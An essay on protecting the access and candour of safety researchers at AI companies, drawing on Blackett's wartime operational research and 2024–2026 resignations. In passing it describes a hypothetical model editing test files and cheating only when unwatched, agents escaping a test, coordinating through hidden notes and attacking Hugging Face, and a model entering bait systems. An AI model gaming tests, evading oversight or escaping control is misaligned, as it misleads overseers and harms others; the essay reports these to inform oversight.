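# Protections for access and candour of safety researchers inside AI companies

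## The researchers, the protections and the wartime precedent

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Safety researchers are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own systems. Some try to get a new model to do harm under controlled conditions, such as breaking into a test network, to learn how capable it is. Others look for signs that a model cheats or hides things, study the computations inside it, or build the filters and monitors placed between it and its users. Their results inform the developer's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangers it tests for, what safeguards each level of danger requires and who decides. They also inform the launch decision, which is whether to release a model to the public or use it inside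 the company.

Safety researchers at AI companies examine their own employer's product, and the protections are rules meant to let them do so honestly. The rules cover what researchers may see, how much computing power and staff time their work gets, who hears the findings, who decides whether to launch, how employees may object or publish, what departing employees must sign, and what retaliation the law forbids. The problem long predates the recent disputes about AI companies. In 1941 the British physicist Patrick Blackett wrote down how civilian scientists should work inside a military command, and enough of the record survives to see which of his terms held up.

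### What the employer controls

A safety researcher depends on the employer for nearly everything. The model is a very large file of numbers on the company's machines. To study it properly, a researcher wants the finished version, earlier versions saved during training, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, the data it learned from, and the logs of what it did when staff used it. This work takes chips, which product teams also want. The researcher also needs an invitation to the meeting where the release date is set. The same company pays the researcher's salary, usually grants a stake in the business, and may sponsor a foreign employee's visa.

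Outsiders find real faults in these models, and they can publish in a way that employees mostly cannot. But an ordinary outsider can test a model only after launch, through the customer interface and with the filters on. If a test produces nothing harmful, the outsider cannot easily tell whether the model is harmless or a filter blocked the attempt. Testers invited in before launch see more, though the developer generally chooses who they are, which version they test and how many days they get. Outsiders cannot raise questions about a model that only the company's staff use and know about.

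### Access and candour

Access here means that a researcher can see the evidence and can present a finding to the person who decides. Candour is the freedom to state that finding in the researcher's own terms, even when it is unwelcome, without suffering reprisals.

An invented case shows why a warning needs both access and candour. A developer plans to release a coding assistant, and a researcher called Ruth has to report on whether it cheats. She gets only the finished model, which passes her tests. She has no permission to open the training logs, which contain forty runs where the model edited the test files so that its broken code would pass. The logs also show that it refrained from cheating only when there was a notice that someone was watching. Ruth honestly reports that she found no sign of cheating.

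Suppose instead that Ruth has the logs and finds the forty runs on Tuesday. Her manager, whose yearly review depends on the Friday date, asks her to call them a known reliability issue. Two colleagues who argued about an earlier launch no longer work there. Afraid for her job, she writes what he asks. In both cases the chief executive reads a reassuring report on Thursday night and cannot tell from it whether Ruth lacked the logs or was afraid to report what they showed. She needs both access to the logs and a promise that she won't be punished, because neither provides the other.

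### The operational research sections

Operational research began with radar. By late 1937 Britain had radar and a modern fighter, the Hurricane, but an air exercise in July 1938 gave disappointing results. A. P. Rowe, who led the radar work on the east coast, proposed research into how the whole system operated rather than how the equipment worked. Miser (1980), in *Operations Research and Systems Analysis*, traces the name to that proposal. INFORMS, the field's professional society, says in *The Origins of OR* that by 1941 the term had widened to cover any research that helped officers develop tactics and plan combat, whether or not it involved new technology. Much of the work was simply collecting figures and doing basic statistics on them.

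An operational research section (ORS) was a group of mostly civilian scientists attached to a British wartime command to analyse its operations and advise its commander-in-chief. The Royal Air Force had separate commands for fighters, bombers and maritime aircraft, and each commander-in-chief made the operational decisions. Fighter Command had scientists at its headquarters from the start of the war, who were named an ORS in June 1941. Coastal Command got its section the same month and Bomber Command in September. By 1943 there were also sections overseas. The fullest account is the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

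The staff came from an odd mixture of fields. Lancaster University's account of Coastal Command's section lists three physicists, three communications experts, four mathematicians, and several physiologists and biologists. Very few of the scientists in these sections had served in the RAF, though some flew on operations to observe them first-hand. Miser puts the total across Britain, Canada and the United States at perhaps 700 by the end of the war.

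Many of those involved thought civilian status kept the scientists impartial. The head of Fighter Command's section disagreed. In his experience senior officers would listen to any expert who knew his job, and putting the scientists into the service would have settled tiresome questions of pay, transport and compensation for injury. His counterpart in the Mediterranean favoured civilian status because a scientist in uniform found it harder to talk to the lower ranks as an equal. This also affected the evidence, since an analyst who wants to know what happened on a sortie has to ask the people who flew it.

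Blackett had been a naval officer in the First World War before he turned to physics. According to INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, the army's Anti-Aircraft Command asked him in August 1940 to assemble a group of scientists, soon known as "Blackett's Circus", and in March 1941 he moved to Coastal Command to work on the threat from U-boats, the German submarines. His *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941) came out of a talk on 16 September that year, in which he explained to senior staff at the Admiralty, the ministry in charge of the navy, what an operational research section was for. The talk and the paper won him the post of Chief Adviser on Operational Research there from 10 December. The RAF was formalising its own sections that autumn, so the paper had a second audience. In 1942 it inspired the US Navy to set up a group to study U-boats.

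### What the scientists got and what they gave up

Blackett began with the raw material of the work, which was the signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records in an operations room. Secrecy kept most of this material from the services' technical establishments, the laboratories that designed the weapons, so he concluded that anyone who wanted to analyse it had to work in or near the operations room. The case for having safety researchers inside an AI company rests on much the same reasoning. Blackett added that the best serving officers were too busy running things to do detailed analysis, and that operational staffs quite often did not know what they were achieving. Scientists could supply the numbers and so help the services avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". He included a small example of how to compare two weapons from a handful of results.

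He also wanted the section to be an integral part of the command and to work closely with its other departments. Fighter Command unintentionally tested this in 1943, when it moved its scientists from headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, near Watford. The scientists were cut off from the operations and intelligence branches, their work soon fell below standard, and headquarters later took them back. Section heads answered to their commander-in-chief and could go to him directly. The Air Ministry's central office for operational research had no authority over them. By the middle of 1943 the lack of common direction was starting to cause problems, for instance in studies of aircraft maintenance that several commands needed at once.

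The sections also chose some of their own problems. In June 1943 Harold Larnder, a radar scientist who had led Fighter Command's section, wrote a paper on reports for Coastal Command's section. He gave three ordinary reasons for writing a report: somebody had asked for it, the section felt that it should, or several small investigations would together make a useful survey. Blackett thought the freedom to choose problems mattered a great deal. In his review of Stephen Budiansky's history *Blackett's War*, McCue quotes Blackett as recalling that the scientists had found the vital problem themselves in most of the important cases.

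The best example is Blackett's work on convoy size. He was assigned to measure how well escort ships and aircraft protected merchant convoys, and he noticed that the number of ships lost per convoy hardly changed with the convoy's size. If, for illustration, every convoy loses four ships, a convoy of thirty loses 13 per cent and a convoy of sixty loses under 7 per cent, so sailing fewer, larger convoys reduces total losses. This finding went beyond his assignment and contradicted naval doctrine. Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself which size he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. The navy took his advice and losses fell sharply. Another analyst explained the pattern only afterwards. Escorts guard the edge of a convoy while merchant ships fill its area, and area grows faster than edge.

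In exchange, the scientists had no power of command. The Air Ministry found that senior scientific officers could strongly influence operations but rarely, if ever, did more than advise. Sometimes their advice had no effect. Blackett's statistics, together with some experimental raids, showed that bombing the concrete U-boat pens in France would achieve almost nothing, and he and his colleague E. J. Williams wanted heavy bombers to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay instead. But the services and the Allies disagreed over how to use heavy bombers, the morality of bombing was also in dispute, and by McCue's account the analysis did not sway the argument. The eventual allocation was close to the right one because the Americans insisted on how the aircraft they had built should be used. Air Marshal John Slessor, who opposed the plan for the Bay, wrote later that the scientists "must stick to their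 lasts". He valued operational research, which he called "absolutely essential" to a modern air force, but objected when scientists used their calculations to tell him where to fight.

### What the memorandum leaves out

Blackett set no terms for leaving a section, claimed no right to publish outside the services, and asked for no law to protect an analyst who annoyed his commander. These issues hardly arose during the war, because secrecy covered everyone, the scientists expected to return to their universities, and no rival firm was waiting to hire them. He did ask for reports to circulate widely within the service, down to the aircrews, where secrecy allowed.

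He said much more about access than about candour. Custom filled part of that gap. In his 1943 paper, Larnder compared the ORS to a court jester, who could say things to the king that would be treason from anyone else. He told his staff to use this privilege occasionally and never abuse it. The privilege held for drafts that stayed within the command.

A custom can easily lapse because it depends on the people who keep it, as may have happened in Bomber Command's section. Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, worked there as a young man. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, he said that the section existed to tell the commander-in-chief, Sir Arthur Harris, what he was doing wrong, but that its head, Basil Dickins, never told Harris anything he did not want to hear. Dickins had the title of scientific adviser and the access that went with it. This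 is one former junior's harsh recollection. Harris thought it "unthinkable" to fight a modern war without such a section, but his praise does not really count against Dyson's account, since a commander who heard only agreeable findings would probably have been pleased with the people who brought them.

### Learning the command's own methods

*The heuristics of war* (Thomas, 2007) argues that the scientists in the sections studied the military's existing planning methods and did not try to replace them. Thomas, a historian of science, compared Blackett with Philip Morse, the physicist who led the American naval work, and found that these methods were already elaborate and technically sophisticated when the scientists arrived. The scientists brought to military knowledge the discipline they were used to applying to their own research. According to the publisher's description of Thomas's later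 book, *Rational Action*, the analysts likewise gathered combat data from 1941 to improve the planning that commanders were already doing.

Blackett's memorandum also supports this reading. He conceded that the scientist very often ends up agreeing with common sense, and is useful because he can put a number to it. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett did not find scientists so modest, and complained that they came with preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. But if Thomas is right, a good part of the sections' value came from knowing the command's work at close hand. A company that protected its safety researchers by separating them from its engineers would lose that benefit.

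### A command is not a company

Blackett and the head of Coastal Command both wanted to sink U-boats and protect merchant ships. When the analysts found that a method was working badly, a commander who acted on the finding got more of what he already wanted. A chief executive may want a safe model as sincerely as the safety researcher does, but also wants revenue and a lead over competitors, and a true finding that delays a launch hurts both. The wartime record suggests how much shared goals matter. The analysts prevailed on depth charges and convoys, where everyone wanted the same thing, but not on the bombers, where the services wanted different things.

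The analysts also learned quickly whether they were right. Airmen had set their depth charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet, because a U-boat had on average 50 seconds to dive before the aircraft arrived. Williams saw that a boat with that much warning could be almost anywhere, and that crews should set the charges shallow and aim for boats that had less warning. They did, and the share of successful attacks rose markedly. Blackett suspected that black aircraft stood out against the overcast Atlantic sky. According to HistoryNet, a few quick experiments confirmed this, the RAF repainted the aircraft white, and sightings and sinkings rose sharply. The officers remained somewhat suspicious of the scientists, but they came to respect such results.

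Safety researchers get some similar fast feedback, as when users find a way round a filter within days of a launch, but they get none on the worst dangers. In the memorandum, Blackett proposed six months of attacks on U-boats as a typical set of data, and no comparable record of AI catastrophes exists. A warning may have been sound even if the company ignored it and nothing happened, and when the company heeds a warning and prevents the harm, the only visible result is a delayed product.

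Finally, the analysts had no financial stake in Coastal Command. Blackett's post at the Admiralty paid £1,200 a year whether or not the navy enlarged its convoys. Safety researchers at frontier developers commonly hold equity, so a finding that postpones a launch can lower the value of what they own. In principle, equity also gives them a reason to support a delay, because a disaster would hurt the share price more. But a serious disaster is unlikely in any one quarter, whereas the cost of a missed launch date is close to certain.

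## Departures from safety teams and what they show

A safety researcher who loses an argument over a launch can resign, but forfeits any equity not yet earned. Since 2024 a number of people have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with public warnings. Some complained that their company had ignored or silenced its safety staff, but not every departure is evidence of this. Others who left had never worked on safety, and several objected to the company's overall direction, which no amount of access or freedom to speak would have changed.

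### OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, resigned in mid-May 2024, as did Jan Leike. Together they had led the Superalignment team, which studied how people might keep control of AI systems much smarter than humans. Sutskever made no complaint. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI under its remaining leaders, and that he was leaving for a personally meaningful project. That project was a rival AI company.

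Leike at first announced only that he had resigned. A few days later he said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) was still quoting two years later. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured when it made the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, its president, then issued a joint statement in which they cited their safety framework and accepted that meeting their own standard might delay releases. Within weeks Leike was doing similar work at Anthropic.

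Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly once it came close to building AI as capable as people. In October 2026, New York Magazine interviewed him and seven other leavers. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职*, by the Chinese newsletter writer 不懂经 (2026), summarised the interviews. Kokotajlo recalled that leaders were good at listening to everyone's opinion and agreeing with it, but then did nothing.

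Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He had run policy research there and later advised the company on how ready it was for more capable AI. He wanted to work on questions that affect the whole industry, and he wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much, though he thought some limits were reasonable. OpenAI publicly supported his decision. Brundage later founded AVERI, an independent auditor of AI companies, because he did not want them to assess themselves.

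### From Sharma to Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*, his letter described several linked crises, of which AI was only one, and how hard he had found it to let values govern actions. He was proud of his work at Anthropic and planned to write and to study poetry. Newspapers took a frightening headline from the letter, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) rightly pointed out that he had not specified why he was leaving.

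In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned through an essay in the New York Times because the company was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that people confide their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs to a chatbot, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024. By February 2026, in a quarrel with Anthropic over a Super Bowl commercial, he was defending it by arguing that it paid for free access. Hitzig objected to a business decision, which a safety researcher would have had no special standing to stop even with every protection in this field.

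Alex Turner worked for more than two years at Google DeepMind on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He announced his resignation in July 2026, after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that in his view put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to NDTV, he had first won support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent DeepMind's leadership a 25-page alternative. Google said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Turner replied that those commitments were not binding.

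The most famous person to leave, Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked on making models more capable rather than on safety, for most of three years at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a long post in the second week of September 2026, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought staff at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, whereas staff at Anthropic understood it well and raced anyway because they trusted their rivals even less (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

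In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up skipping steps in its oversight. He told New York Magazine that he decided to leave after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. Some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of an international agreement. Coxon left because he wanted no part in the plan he had heard, not because he had been refused data or a hearing.

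Two senior colleagues publicly endorsed Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself, and wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Hubinger and Marks confirmed what people inside the company believe, but neither they nor Coxon reported that Anthropic had broken a safety rule. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down.

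### The autumn of 2026

Joe Benton, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic about a week before Coxon's post. According to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*, he had managed the team working on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems too capable for a person to check directly. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an accident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. In that accident, in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton moved to METR, an outside body that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the attack. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* names three people who left Google DeepMind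 after Coxon resigned: Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches, though other people measured the risks he described. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error and that this no longer worked. He argued that frontier developers should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of backup to survive a human mistake. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints passages in which Robinson added that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

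Robinson told the interviewer in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that losing control of an AI system worried him most, though he thought the danger was still some way off. Zvi took him to be worried mainly about ordinary engineering failures, which isn't quite what he said.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, went further and called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

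In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said a manager told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and received nothing in writing, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). People outside the company cannot yet tell which account is right.

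A researcher named Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic around September, published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he had resigned partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better. By December he also thought the company was too suspicious of its rivals, especially OpenAI. While he worked there, he had not realised that this distrust might be turning them into enemies. He still praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety.

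### What the leavers complained of

The table matches each resignation to the protection that the stated reason concerns.

| Person | Left | Work | What the stated reason concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance research | A hearing that changed nothing; the company's course |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Led safety research | No complaint |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Led safety research | Resources; the company's priorities |
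| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy research and advice | Freedom to publish |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Led safety research | Not specified |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Research, with an objection to advertising | A business decision |
| Turner | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Safety research | A military contract |
| Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Led safety research | The industry's course |
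| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Capabilities research | The industry's course |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic, about September 2026 | Research | In part, doubt that the company made the world better |
| Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Safety reports and policy | Culture and pace; no time to press for change |

Only Leike and Brundage complained mainly about something that a specific protection could provide. A guaranteed share of computing power would have addressed part of Leike's complaint, and a looser publication policy might have kept Brundage at the company for a while. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. His case is harder to classify, because more staff and a slower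 schedule would have helped him, so part of his complaint concerns resources.

Nobody in the table gave a lack of access to models, data or meetings as the main reason for leaving. This doesn't mean that access is adequate, because people don't resign over refusals they don't know about, as in the hypothetical case of Ruth, who never saw the training logs.

Turner and Kokotajlo were heard, or at least allowed to make their case, but did not prevail. The wartime scientists also lost when they argued for moving heavy bombers to the Bay of Biscay. A right to be heard does not guarantee that the company will take a researcher's advice, and a researcher who thinks its basic plan is reckless will probably leave eventually, even if the chief executive listens politely.

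### How many have left

The best-known count comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of very capable AI from about thirty to about sixteen. He knew the staff well, but he was a critic, worked partly from memory, and decided himself whom to count.

If nobody new had joined, that makes fourteen departures. Whether that is a lot depends on how fast comparable researchers were leaving. If they normally leave at 20 per cent a year, a group of thirty would lose six people in an average year, and would lose fourteen or more by chance about one year in a thousand. But the ordinary rate at OpenAI could have been 35 per cent, since its board had sacked its chief executive in November 2023 and taken him back within days, and rivals were bidding for its staff. At that rate, fourteen or more people would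 leave about one year in eight. No public data settle which rate is closer to the truth, so the count alone cannot show whether departures were unusually high.

Other counts are less reliable. A list that circulated in May 2024 named seven people who had left in the previous six months. Dividing that number by the Superalignment team's roughly twenty members does not give a meaningful rate, because Kokotajlo had never belonged to the team and OpenAI had dismissed another of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner. The lists that newspapers printed in 2026 have no denominator, and nearly all of them include Coxon. For example, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) includes him among the people who had quit over safety concerns, which describes his motive correctly but does not measure the turnover of safety teams.

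### Why resignations are hard to read

Many people leave AI companies for reasons that have little to do with safety. OpenAI's chief technology officer and chief research officer both resigned a month after Fortune published Kokotajlo's count, and two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours of each other in the week of Sharma's letter. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) puts the pay of the most sought-after researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Offers that large make some turnover certain. A safety researcher who joins a rival for more money may also sincerely mention safety concerns when leaving, and a reader of their statement cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

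Coxon's case involves less of a financial conflict of interest than most. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left after four. He did keep a stake in OpenAI, which stood to gain if a rival looked bad, but in November he pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Given how much money he is giving up, he very probably means what he says, though his forecast could still be wrong.

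Quiet departures may matter more than public ones. William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024, listing some of the work he had done there but not his reasons for leaving. Asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". OpenAI's exit agreements at the time forbade departing staff to criticise the company, on pain of losing equity they had already earned, so outsiders could not tell whether people who left quietly were content or bound by contract. Reporters, meanwhile, write about the people who post dramatic letters. This coverage makes alarm seem more common among leavers than it is, while silence hides some of the alarm that exists, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

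Safety teams also attract people who were already worried. Most of New York Magazine's interviewees knew the dangers before they joined, and many had joined because of them. Their trust in the companies changed after they joined. People with such worries would probably resign on principle more often than engineers who work on search or billing, even at a company that treated them impeccably.

A low number of departures does not show that all is well either. By Nolan's figure, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research, and nearly all of them stayed in their jobs. Coxon told New York Magazine that staying in a laboratory was one way of coping with helplessness, because employees could at least watch the next model being trained. Freeman Dyson believed that his chief in Bomber Command withheld unwelcome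 findings, yet he served until the war ended. He could hardly have changed employers in wartime, but low turnover there plainly did not mean that the staff were candid.

Korbak's case shows how unreliable outward signs of candour can be. On 11 September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, he posted that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. That day, the post would have seemed like good evidence of candour at OpenAI, but the company dismissed him about three weeks later. If OpenAI's account is true, the two events are unrelated, but his former colleagues do not know that, and some may now hesitate to write the same thing.

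It makes more sense to assess each leaver's testimony than to count the departures. Leike's claim about computing power was specific, and OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it. Robinson's claim about missing expertise was just as specific, and Achiam, who had no resignation to justify, agreed with it. Coxon and Benton mainly offered a judgement about where the race leads. They may well be right, but an outsider can test that judgement only by examining their arguments, and their experience at Anthropic adds fairly little weight to it. That experience matters more for their reports of what colleagues privately believe, which Hubinger's and Marks's agreement strongly supports.

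### Evidence that would settle the question

The companies already hold most of the missing data. Each could publish yearly retention rates for its safety teams and for capabilities researchers of similar seniority and length of service. The figures would need to separate resignations from dismissals and from moves between teams, because a company can empty a safety team by reassigning its members. They should also include how close each leaver was to a vesting date. Going by the arithmetic for thirty people, a single team is too small to show much in one year, so an analyst would need to pool data from several companies over several years.

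Retention figures would show whether safety researchers leave unusually often, but not why. To find the cause, an outside body would have to interview everyone who leaves, including those who leave quietly, and ask them all the same questions: whether they had asked for data or computing power and not received it, whether they had raised a concern, with whom and what happened next, and whether anyone had pressed them to soften a finding. The company would need to release them from confidentiality for the interview, and the body would publish only combined results, because a single detail can identify someone on such a small team. It should also put the same questions to a sample of those who stay. If safety researchers leave no faster than their colleagues and few of them report a refusal, then public resignations mostly express disagreement about the AI race itself. If many report the same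 kind of refusal, the company will know which protection to fix.

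## Access to data, models and meetings

Anyone who asks departing researchers whether the company refused them access needs some idea of what the researchers could reasonably have asked to see. The table lists such material, almost all of which already exists inside the company.

| What the researcher sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The model before and after the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests | What the model can do, and how much of its safety depends on refusals and filters |
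| The model's internal computations | Whether its stated reasoning matches what it is computing |
| Training records, including the data, the tasks and versions saved along the way | Where a bad habit began and how often it appeared before anyone noticed |
| Transcripts of tests | How the model passed, and whether it cheated or recognised the test |
| Transcripts of use inside the company | How the model behaves on real work with real permissions |
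| Incident reports | Failures that other teams have already seen |
| The launch timetable, including the date when staff start using the model | How much time is left for testing, and which version people will get |
| Meetings where staff choose tests, safeguards and dates | Which questions the decision depends on, while an answer can still change it |

The version of a model without safeguards matters most for judging what the model might do. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test those agents had been working on and added bait: surrounding systems that the model had no legitimate reason to enter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and the newer Astra never did. A tester with access only to the customer version of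 Sol could not have measured that 56 per cent rate. Astra's result needs checking too, because a model that recognised the bait as a test would also score zero, and a researcher would need the transcripts or the model's internals to rule that out.

Researchers study a model's internals, which they cannot access through a chat window, to look for gaps between the model's description of what it is doing and what it is actually doing. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that auditing a model's alignment was getting really hard and needed new techniques, possibly of this kind, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

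The Hugging Face attack also shows why training records are useful. The agents coordinated by leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the model that did most of the damage was trained while an earlier version of this message board was open. Someone who read only the July transcripts would see the notes but not where the habit may have started. METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and automated searches of the training data for earlier cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds a more demanding request, to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. Employees who have to prevent the next incident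 need at least as much access.

Incident reports help only if they reach people who understand them. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Agents broke into the software store on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered the break-in on 5 July, after the store had stopped working. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI has accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But wider circulation might not have been enough, because on 27 June the staff on call connected some suspicious activity to the message board and still advised that the test could continue.

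The timetable has to cover internal use because a model often gets its first real permissions then. OpenAI said that outside safety tests had finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. It was responding to *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey of five developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades their safety work. A researcher who knew only the public launch date would have planned for the wrong deadline.

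### Beside the operations room

Blackett had two reasons for putting scientists near the operations room. The first was that secrecy kept operational records from the weapons laboratories. The second was that a command's requests for new equipment went through a ministry to a laboratory, and only the people at the command's end knew what happened on operations. A scientist there could explain the crews' difficulties to the laboratory and the technical possibilities to the staff. Blackett thought the lack of such discussion had already wasted a good deal of effort.

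Photographs from night raids showed the value of raw records even before Bomber Command had its own section of scientists. In the summer of 1941, the Prime Minister's statisticians examined the photographs and concluded that only about a quarter of the bombers reported to have attacked their targets had done so. The Air Ministry later put the share even lower. The crews navigated largely by dead reckoning (estimating position from speed, heading and time), and many probably believed their own reports. When Bomber Command set up its section that September, the scientists got access to all information about past operations. An AI agent's summary of its own work similarly needs to be checked against the log.

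Even full access to records is of little use if nobody wrote down the right things. In Bomber Command, intelligence officers questioned each returning crew and filled in a form called the Sortie Raid Report. The form grew out of a discussion among group commanders in August 1941, and all the operational groups were using it by April 1942. The questions changed to suit the branches that used the answers, especially the operational research section, and the command dropped questions it no longer needed, to spare tired crews. The analysts wanted the minute of the attack, the height, heading and airspeed, and what the bomb aimer had in his sight. They used these details to chart the whole raid, with a column for each minute and a square for each aircraft. The chart was so large that they called it the "Table-cloth". Crews also noted when they saw a marker burst, which helped the analysts identify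 German decoys.

The equivalent today is a say in what the company records and monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, before the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. A researcher allowed to read every alert would still have seen none from the unmonitored runs.

Fighter Command's scientists did less effective work after the move to Garston in 1943, which suggests that distance can reduce analysts' access even when they keep their posts. The move may not have been the only cause, since the section already had looser ties to its operational branches than Coastal Command's did, and a mass of routine statistics had swollen its staff and diluted its scientific talent. Still, the Air Ministry's historians blamed the separation, and Harris thought that scientists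 on short attachments could never be as useful as those who "share the life of the Command". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* makes a similar argument for putting risk analysts in the teams that build AI systems, since warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and not acted on.

In the last of the RAF cases, from the early days at Coastal Command, the staff decided to replace the 250-pound depth charge with a 600-pound bomb at a meeting that nobody from the operational research section attended. The Air Ministry's account calls the decision almost certainly a mistake. The depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war, and if the command had needed a replacement, a 100-pound bomb would have been better. Had the analysts been there, they could have argued against the decision, though they might have lost, as they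 did in other cases.

A company that supplies any file a researcher asks for still gives too little access, because researchers can't ask for a log they don't know exists. The wartime analysts found many of their best problems themselves, including convoy size and, according to a review on the Naval Submarine League's site of Budiansky's book, depth-charge settings and the allocation of bombers.

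### How much data a finding needs

In his memorandum, Blackett asks staff officers to suppose that a technical department has calculated that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B. Over some period of operations, A scores two successes and B scores four. He asks whether these results prove that B is better.

He pointed his readers to the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare events varies by luck. If the average number of hits in a given time is m, the chance of exactly x hits is e⁻ᵐmˣ/x!. Suppose that crews used the two weapons equally often. If the department is right, A should have three successes for every two of B's, so each success has a 0.6 chance of being A's. The chance that A gets two or fewer of the six is then:

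0.4⁶ + (6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵) + (15 × 0.6² × 0.4⁴) = 0.179

So even if the calculation were correct, a result at least this bad for A would occur about 18 per cent of the time, which makes four successes to two weak evidence. With ten times the data in the same proportion, forty successes to twenty, luck would produce such a result less than one time in ten thousand, and the department would have to look for its mistake.

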